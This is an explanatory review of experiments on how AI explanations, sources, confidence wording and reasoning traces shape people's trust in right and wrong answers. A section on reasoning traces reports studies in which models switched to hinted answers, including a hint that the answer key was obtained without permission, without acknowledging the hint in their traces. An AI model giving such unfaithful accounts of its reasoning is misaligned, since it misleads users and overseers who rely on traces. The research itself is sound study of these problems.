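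Sieker and colleagues hoped that explanations would help people identify the defect. If they did, people who saw explanations should have rated the AI's colour recognition as low as the other group did, or lower, and rated the abilities that still worked higher. The table shows the average ratings, weighting each combination of model and picture type equally.

| The AI... | Greyscale input (wrong answers): no explanation | Greyscale input: explanation | Colour input (correct answers): no explanation | Colour input: explanation |
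|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| is competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Whether or not they saw explanations, people marked about nine in ten wrong answers as incorrect. But when the answer was wrong, those who saw an explanation rated the AI higher on everything, including the ability it lacked.

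All five increases were statistically significant. The tests seem to have treated every rating as independent, even though each person gave many, so the tiny p-values overstate how certain the result is. The consistency of the effect is more reassuring, since explanations raised all five ratings for every combination of model and picture type.

People may have been right to rate the AI higher at recognising shapes, since a greyscale picture still shows them. The clearest error was the increase of about half a point for colours. The average rating for colours still stayed well below the middle of the scale, so the explanations weakened a correct judgement without reversing it.

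Explanations also did little to help people single out the defect. Both groups rated colours lower than shapes, materials and the scene, by an average of 0.3 points without explanations and 0.4 with them. The researchers had not expected people who saw only answers to notice any difference.

According to the article's abstract, explanations generally increased the system's perceived competence "regardless of its actual performance". The results for correct answers don't support this. With explanations, overall competence ratings for these answers rose slightly for the computer-generated scenes but fell for the photographs, and the average across both fell from 4.5 to 4.3. Sieker and colleagues cite the significant difference between the two groups as further support for their claim, but the average difference is in the opposite direction. Ratings fell most for a model that wrote its explanations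 in a separate step after choosing the answer. People found those explanations less consistent with the pictures, so a poor explanation can apparently make a system look worse even when its answer is correct.

### How an explanation hid the defect

When the system received the summer photograph in greyscale, it answered "fall" and added that "the trees are green and the grass is dry". The image contained no colour, but the system had learned from explanations that people had written about colour photographs, so "green" was a good guess for a tree. A user who saw only the answer might suspect that the system had missed the green leaves. The explanation weakens that suspicion by mentioning green trees.

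The questions about the computer-generated scenes often supplied the colour, since 59 of the 64 contained a colour word. One asked whether there were more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. The system with greyscale input answered yes and mentioned "a large yellow shiny cylinder", although the scene contained no large yellow shiny object. A system that took its colour words only from the picture would have left them out or got many wrong, and either would have helped users find the defect.

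The participants did notice that something was wrong. On average, they rated the explanations for wrong answers only 1.5 to 2.0 for consistency with the picture, depending on the model and picture type, but 3.3 to 3.5 for fluency. Sieker and colleagues argue that fluent text makes a system seem to have a competence it may lack. This is plausible, but they did not compare fluent explanations with clumsy ones. People may instead have given the system credit for the parts that were right, such as a correctly identified cube.

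Developers could miss the same defect if they relied on automatic tests. The researchers used BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to a reference text, to compare the systems' explanations with the reference explanations in each data set. Scores were 0.71 to 0.76 with colour input and 0.70 to 0.74 with greyscale input, but people's ratings for consistency with the picture fell from 3.6–4.6 to 1.5–2.0. BERTScore can stay high when the answer is wrong because the explanation can still use nearly the same words as an explanation of the right answer.

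The experiment may be a poor guide to how large the effect would be with current systems. One of the models tested wrote its sentences with a reduced version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers left out ChatGPT and similar systems because they wanted models built specifically to explain their answers. They also could not get several other models of that kind to work. A newer system might point out that the picture is black and white.

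Sieker and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one kind of defect and introduced it after training. A model trained on faulty pictures might have a defect that is harder to notice.

Another limit is that participants never watched one colour-blind system make repeated mistakes, because the researchers mixed answers from models with and without colour input to stop participants from getting used to a pattern. The ratings therefore show what participants inferred from single answers. A regular user might eventually notice that the system kept getting colours wrong.

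### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand things much simpler than AI. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. People reported less understanding after trying to explain the items than before.

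The illusion is more specific than general overconfidence. Mills and Keil (2004) report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. People may also notice a device's visible parts and overlook the hidden ones.

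The usual test has a weakness, however. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. In this and two further experiments, people who tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about others. For example, trying to explain a zip made people less sure that they knew how snow forms. A lower second rating may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a gap in someone's knowledge of zips, so researchers also need to test what people know.

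### Feeling that one understands a model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) combined ratings with such a test. They asked 147 people to imagine lending money through an online platform. A table showed 16 loan requests and an AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Red cells marked facts that raised the estimate, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. Users could hover over a cell to see the size of its effect, load more requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

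The colours came from SHAP, the method of dividing credit that Kaur's data scientists often misread. Each prediction is the average risk plus the contributions of the borrower's characteristics:

predicted risk = average risk + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + ...

This sum is exact for each borrower, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how the model treats borrowers in general. In an invented example, a model predicts a 60% risk for people who are both self-employed and living in the countryside, and 20% for everyone else. If the four possible groups are equally large, the average is 30%, and SHAP gives these contributions in percentage points:

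| Borrower | Average risk | From type of work | From place | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, countryside | 30% | +15 | +15 | 60% |
| Self-employed, city | 30% | +5 | −15 | 20% |
| Employee, countryside | 30% | −15 | +5 | 20% |
| Employee, city | 30% | −5 | −5 | 20% |

The fourth row shows that this borrower's risk would be 20% whether or not she were an employee, but a user who looks only at the second row may conclude that she would be a lower risk as an employee. The explanation is correct by SHAP's definition, but the user needs to compare several borrowers to discover that the two characteristics matter only in combination.

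In the experiment, 40 people took part supervised by video, and 107 university graduates took part online without supervision. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the characteristics, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood how the characteristics combined.

| Average rating after... | Supervised | Online |
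|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to choose the model's predicted risk for a borrower from five ranges, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Supervised participants answered 2.85 questions correctly on average and online participants 2.66, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations.

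Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimated how much they had learned from the explanations. The results clearly show that people overestimated their understanding, but are weaker evidence that the explanations caused this. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and the explanations added just 0.42. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so participants' actual understanding may have improved as well. To find out, researchers would need to give the same test to a group that had seen only predictions.

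Seeing the test results made people less confident, but taking the test alone did not. Writing a description helped only the supervised group, who had also spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations. So a product that only asks users to reflect on what they have learned may do little to help those in a hurry.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. Some reduced what they saw to memorable rules, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and overlooked another characteristic that also mattered. Others assumed that increasing a factor, such as the number of dependents, would always have an effect in the same direction. When it did not, they called the AI illogical instead of revising their understanding of it.

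### More detail about the training data

Fuller explanations might seem to be the remedy for this illusion. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) discuss a study in which 32 participants assessed AI systems using explanations of the systems' training data, such as its source, contents and intended uses. Some explanations were summaries, and others covered the same core content in detail.

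The detailed explanations led participants to report more trust, fairness, understanding and learning. Participants preferred them even though they took significantly more mental effort. Letting people open the information bit by bit did not reliably reduce that effort. Mental effort averaged only 3.5 on a seven-point scale even with the detailed version, and Anik and Bunt do not count it as a clear pitfall.

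They are more concerned that the detailed explanations may have made participants feel they understood the systems better than they did. This is an inference from the work on explanatory depth, and the study did not demonstrate it. People who read more about a system's data may really understand it better, and would then be right to report more understanding and perhaps more trust.

Anik and Bunt tried to measure actual understanding by asking participants to name each system's advantages and disadvantages. They found the answers hard to score because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also skipped parts of the detailed explanations, which could have left them with an incomplete mental model. Participants made no decisions with real consequences, so the study can't show whether feeling better informed would have led them to accept wrong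 output.

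## Chatbot answers with written explanations

Sieker and colleagues had trouble finding systems that justified their answers. Chatbots based on large language models now do this by default. Someone who asks one whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado gets a yes or no followed by supporting details. The same model writes both, and it can support a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

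Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggest that chatbots explain their answers because of how they are trained. Developers adjust language models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer longer ones. The explanations give reasons why an answer is correct, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Yet nine of the 16 people the researchers interviewed thought that ChatGPT's answers described, at least to some extent, how it had reached them. A few interviewees who knew the technology well disagreed. One said that developers had trained ChatGPT to give answers that "look like an explanation" because users find those most useful.

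These 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions in June 2024. They gave the same answer as its first response in 33 of the 34 cases where that response was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Their confidence in those wrong answers averaged 6.15 out of 7.

Participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only 8. Further conversation with the chatbot therefore raised people's confidence more often than it corrected their answers. Opening a source seemed to help more. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

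### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 American adults to separate the effects of explanations and sources. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was right on four. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Participants never learned which answers were right.

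| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Final accuracy (Theta right 50% of the time) | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Final accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

The last two rows come from applying the formula for final accuracy to the first two. The bottom row assumes that people would treat a better chatbot's answers the same way.

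Even without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They took surprising facts from two children's books and kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore usually seemed more plausible, and people who saw only Theta's answer did worse than chance.

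When answers came without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. When sources were present, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points. With about 300 answers in each condition, the 4.6-point rise could easily be chance. Across both comparisons, though, people accepted 73.2% of wrong answers without an explanation and 79.9% with one, which is unlikely to be chance. The increase in overreliance therefore seems real but modest.

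The explanations did not help participants catch mistakes, perhaps because they seemed to justify wrong answers as well as right ones. On a seven-point scale for how well a response justified its answer, participants rated explanations of right answers 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Participants also wanted to ask a follow-up question for only 28% of wrong answers that came with an explanation, compared with 65% of those without an explanation or sources.

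Based on this experiment, explanations could still improve people's accuracy on average if the chatbot is right more than about 30% of the time, and most chatbots people use are right far more often than that. But a user who relies on a good chatbot has most to gain from noticing its rare mistakes, and the explanations made people slightly worse at noticing mistakes.

When there was no explanation, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people opened a source for one of Theta's wrong answers, they still accepted the answer 63% of the time. They gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they did not open a source. People chose whether to click, so this difference may partly reflect how careful they were.

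Kim and colleagues checked that the sources in their study were real and relevant, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their statements. Some participants wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible, so a list of poor links could increase overreliance among people who never open them.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, it wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

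People accepted 73.2% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, so contradictory explanations were not clearly better than none. The comparison also rests on three questions, which may have been easier than the rest.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, removed this second problem by giving 604 people consistent and contradictory explanations for both right and wrong answers. In one contradictory explanation, the chatbot, Theta, said people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that the authorities had banned diving there. People accepted 85% of the answers with consistent explanations and 62% of those with contradictory ones.

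In this experiment, the researchers put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally often, so a contradiction gave no information about whether an answer was right. People still rejected contradictory answers more often. In ChatGPT's unaltered explanations, contradictions were a useful warning, because they appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and none of the 12 for right answers. But a reader who relied on them would have missed the other nine wrong answers.

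Some participants had first watched a short video that presented language models as machines. They accepted only 57% of the contradictory answers, though the video did not significantly change how often they agreed with Theta overall. This suggests that some people who overlook a contradiction could notice it if they read more sceptically.

### What the model's probabilities show and what readers believe

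A chatbot could also warn readers by expressing doubt when its answer is likely to be wrong. Language models assign probabilities to possible answers, and on multiple-choice questions these can be a reasonable guide to accuracy. Chatbots usually don't show these probabilities, so readers have to judge an answer from its text.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' estimates with these probabilities and distinguished two ways readers can do worse than the model. Their estimates can match the actual rate of correct answers less closely (the calibration gap), or they can separate right answers from wrong ones less well (the discrimination gap).

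Suppose a chatbot gets six of ten questions right. A reader who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right is poorly calibrated. If she lowers every estimate to 60%, she is perfectly calibrated, but she still can't tell which six answers to accept.

The researchers gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. For the exam questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Then 301 people read the questions with the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

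People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. The choice of questions may have contributed to this, because the researchers deliberately included many on which a model was unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, so someone with a fair idea of how often a chatbot is usually right would have been too optimistic. But the choice of questions can't explain why the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers did. The explanations failed to convey useful information that the models contained.

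In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Length is therefore a poor reason to believe an answer, but developers may make explanations longer if they train chatbots to produce what people prefer.

Both gaps narrowed when the wording of an explanation matched the model's probability, so that an answer with a low probability began with an expression of doubt. Unlike sources, this wording helps readers who don't check anything. But it requires the model's probabilities to be sound, and readers have to take the expressed doubt or certainty on trust. When the trivia players described earlier saw confidence numbers from two AI systems at once, the numbers were almost useless for choosing between the systems.

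### An explanation instead of the document

When readers can check an answer against a document, they don't have to judge it by its wording. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model's explanation replaces the document. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers planted errors in about 30% of them.

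One group of 54 could search the whole article. Another group saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer. The last group saw only a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

| | Whole article | Retrieved paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
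| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, so explanations look like a convenient way to save time. But the group with explanations was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers. The averages allow a rough estimate of how much worse. Right answers that people accept count equally towards acceptance and accuracy, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers. Since 30% of the answers were wrong,

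share of wrong answers accepted = (0.3 + acceptance − accuracy) / 0.6.

By this estimate, people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers when they had the whole article, 19% with the retrieved paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. Overall accuracy barely reflected this problem because people with explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers. The 60% matters more than overall accuracy because the task was to catch errors.

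However, the instructions misled participants about the explanations, which makes their mistakes more understandable. Participants read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, right or wrong. For some wrong answers, the model still explained why they were incorrect, and the researchers kept these explanations. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped people find them. The study is strong evidence against presenting a one-sided justification as a check, but weaker evidence against explanations in general.

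The explanations also unexpectedly increased people's trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, although people trusted the explanations themselves no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. They may have accepted more answers and then inferred that the AI was good.

Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple facts, such as the location of a study, but for lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. The group that saw three paragraphs accepted only 65% of answers when 70% were right, and three paragraphs may also leave out something that a summary depends on. Irons and colleagues describe these comparisons between types of fact as exploratory. Their participants had no particular stake in the data, so professional curators might have checked more carefully.

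### An explanation next to the evidence

Many products show an explanation and its evidence together. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this with 208 people, who assessed eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. For each claim, the AI gave a true-or-false prediction and a certainty level, and participants could click to see two evidence documents on the same page. The AI was right about half the claims.

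One group read verdict explanations, which gave reasons for the prediction. Another read uncertainty explanations, which described the passages that made the AI more or less certain. The control group read only a sentence restating the prediction and its certainty. Participants then chose to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
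|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

People opened far more evidence than in the experiment with Theta, probably in part because they didn't have to leave the page. Only three of the 208 people opened none. But both types of explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. Since the researchers assigned the explanations at random, there is good reason to think that a written explanation can replace some of people's own checking.

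The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's predictions, right or wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to evidence. The result is compatible with this conclusion but doesn't establish it. People used wrong predictions 4 points more often with verdict explanations, close to the 4.6 points that explanations alone added in the experiment with Theta. A study of this size could easily miss a real effect that small.

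The fact-checkers used wrong predictions much less often than Theta's users accepted its wrong answers, but the two figures aren't comparable. Theta's users had to choose an answer, whereas the fact-checkers could ask for more research without penalty instead of deciding whether the claim was true.

The uncertainty explanations were meant to reduce overreliance, but some readers found them confusing. One example dealt with the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as was used to build it. The evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation counted the headline as evidence against the claim, but also counted part of its wording as support. This may have accurately described what affected the model's certainty, in which case it showed that the model handled the headline badly. A reader who expected a sensible argument would probably be puzzled.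 Other participants did use explanations to find the model's mistakes, and one reported that they could sometimes "spot errors in the AI's logic".

People who are given evidence don't always judge it well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants looked for other signs of reliability, especially statistics. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had numbers from "respectable sources", although nothing on the page identified the sources. People seem to have found documents more credible when they contained numbers, much as they found the robot more credible when it displayed numbers.

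### When written explanations help

Gor and colleagues ran a trivia tournament with more favourable results. Teams answered 42.8% of the bonus questions correctly on their own and 81.7% after seeing suggestions from two AI systems. A randomly chosen suggestion was right 59.4% of the time, so the teams did more than copy. They also improved with practice. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% later.

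Explanations probably account for only a small part of this success. A researcher who watched recordings of the games attributed 54.8% of the teams' revised answers to agreement between the AI systems, 35% to the players' own knowledge and 4.4% to explanations. But explanations that cited clues from the question sometimes helped. In one case, one system agreed with the team's answer and reported 95% confidence, while the other disagreed and reported 80%. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the question better, and switched to the right answer.

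Another question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and suggested carbon with 93% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9 can work out that the answer is number 7, nitrogen. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer.

The players could compare these explanations, unlike Theta's, with something the AI had not written, such as the question or their own knowledge. Theta's users had not chosen the topic or the answer beforehand, and the pilot study had ensured that most people would know little about the topic. They had only the explanation unless they opened a source or noticed a contradiction. The people who checked extracted facts with only a model's justification were in a similar position.

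This difference fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. But none of these experiments tested this idea by giving the same people the same explanation with and without something to compare it to. The trivia players also had years of experience and wanted to win.

Designers can't get the benefit just by making explanations look well supported. Gor and colleagues found that being grounded in evidence from the question was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both a right answer and what players chose. Players also favoured explanations with quotations, so a chatbot trained to win users' approval could learn to quote more without becoming more accurate.

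Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting sources or placing them above the explanation, so that people look at them before the chatbot's reasons. They also propose software that detects and marks contradictions. They tested neither idea in their experiment, and the software would not flag a wrong answer with a consistent explanation.

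## Reasoning traces shown to users

Most of the chatbot explanations described so far justified an answer that already existed. A model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, so the trace seems a better guide to how the model reached its answer. Language models generate text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything already written. A model that has written out a calculation can therefore use the result in its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long traces because this improves the models' answers to hard questions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists planning, inspecting alternatives and recovering from ambiguity among the benefits.

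A trace also looks like a person thinking aloud. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) includes one that the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote while solving an integral. The trace contains a shortcut, then the question "But wait: Is that property always valid?", then a proof and more of the solution. Readers can easily take this for a record of how the model found the answer.

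*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes one test of whether a trace is faithful, in which researchers change the trace and check whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer. A faithful trace can still be wrong, since it may accurately show a false step that the model relied on.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

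Another test is to add something to the question that should not affect the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models misleading cues, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The models changed their answers in response to the cues but did not mention them in their step-by-step explanations.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises their results and repeats the test on other models. It has four steps:

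1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple ratio:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers.

Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Some of these models were from late 2025 and early 2026. Larger models were not consistently better.

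Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. The definition matters, and Young scored the same traces in two ways. In one, the model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program first searched for telltale words, such as a mention of the professor, and three models judged only the traces that had none.

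| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by word search first |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data label this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

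In the second row, nearly every trace seems to have mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that the trace didn't rely on the professor's opinion. Many models apparently noted the opinion and then argued for the same answer on other grounds. A reader would see the professor mentioned and still get the wrong idea of why the model chose that answer.

Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young tried a sixth hint that only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it in about 3% of runs, compared with about 11% when the hint was an earlier conversation. If models choose a given wrong answer by chance 3% of the time, the acknowledgement rate for the earlier-conversation hint would be about half rather than 35.5%. This correction is rough, but it shows that the lowest figure in the table may exaggerate how much models leave out.

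*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model more likely to write an argument for answer B, which then leads it to choose B. The trace would accurately show the argument the model used and omit only what prompted it. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the similar possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up over many sentences. The paper has the model rewrite its trace from different points, which can show where the answer starts to shift.

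The objection is a good reason not to treat every unmentioned hint as proof that the trace was irrelevant to the answer. But a trace can mislead a user even if the model used every argument in it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion wants to know whether the first opinion influenced the answer, and the trace may leave that out.

Omissions may also depend on the kind of hint. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A user who sees the model openly reject bad advice could wrongly conclude that it always discloses what influenced it.

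Researchers can make some traces faithful by design. Young cites work by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program therefore shows how the system reached its answer, though the model may have translated the question badly. This doesn't work for questions that nobody can turn into code, such as whether a letter of apology sounds sincere.

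### Reading a trace in the wrong way

Even if a trace affects the answer, readers may misjudge how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, had two models solve 15 simple maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time from each trace and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the removed one.

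Eighty people with university degrees tried to find these dependencies. In each of 50 questions, they saw part of a trace and chose which of four earlier sentences had affected a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

One question shows why the test is harder than it sounds. In the problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence in the trace gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that contains the figure. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model went on to a different step. Removing the sentence with the figure made no difference, presumably because the model could still read "60 m" in the problem itself.

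So the participants could have understood the arithmetic perfectly and still failed to predict which sentence would influence the model's next one. Levy and colleagues conclude that readers should investigate a trace rather than take it at face value. This seems right, but the experiment can't show that people misunderstood how the models reached their final answers, because the models got all 15 problems right and the researchers tested effects on later sentences, not on the answer.

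### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues studied whether traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited 125 people online who had finished high school and gave each eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the notoriously difficult entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problems themselves.

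DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One saw the full trace that DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering.
- One saw a summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini.
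- One saw a one-sided explanation, in which a different model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct.
- One saw a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. They also conclude that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures don't support either conclusion for traces.

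| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

People who saw traces accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, but many more right ones. The gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large with traces as with two-sided explanations. The index d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.57 with traces and 0.54 with two-sided explanations, compared with 0.16 with the answer alone.

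The last column shows the measure that gives the article its title. Palod and colleagues define it as

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

By this measure, the group without explanations did worst. The researchers attribute this to people knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it also means that the traces were useful to them. The article nevertheless states that only two-sided explanations reduced false trust below the level for answers alone, when all four kinds did.

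Traces also did well among people who said they could not solve a problem, the users who depend most on the AI. Their accuracy was 58.9% with traces, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with answers alone. Two-sided explanations did better among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. These differences are small and come from subsets of small groups, so they could easily be due to chance.

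### What the significance tests leave out

The main claim about traces requires comparing the group shown traces with the group shown no explanation, but the appendix doesn't report that comparison. It compares each of the other groups with the two-sided group. The trace and two-sided groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.933), acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.139) or acceptance of right ones (p = 0.072).

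Two of the 12 comparisons of people's judgements were statistically significant. People accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones (p = 0.017), and they were more accurate with two-sided explanations than with answers alone (p = 0.032). But in the same appendix, the margin of error for the size of each difference includes zero, so the evidence for two-sided explanations is fragile. If the accuracy result holds, people are probably also more accurate with traces than with answers alone, since they were as accurate with traces as with two-sided explanations.

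By a rough calculation, the difference between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 15 points larger with traces than without any explanation. The standard error of that estimate is about 10 points, even if we treat each person's eight judgements as independent. So the experiment does not establish that traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it gives even less support to the claim that they cause people to accept wrong ones.

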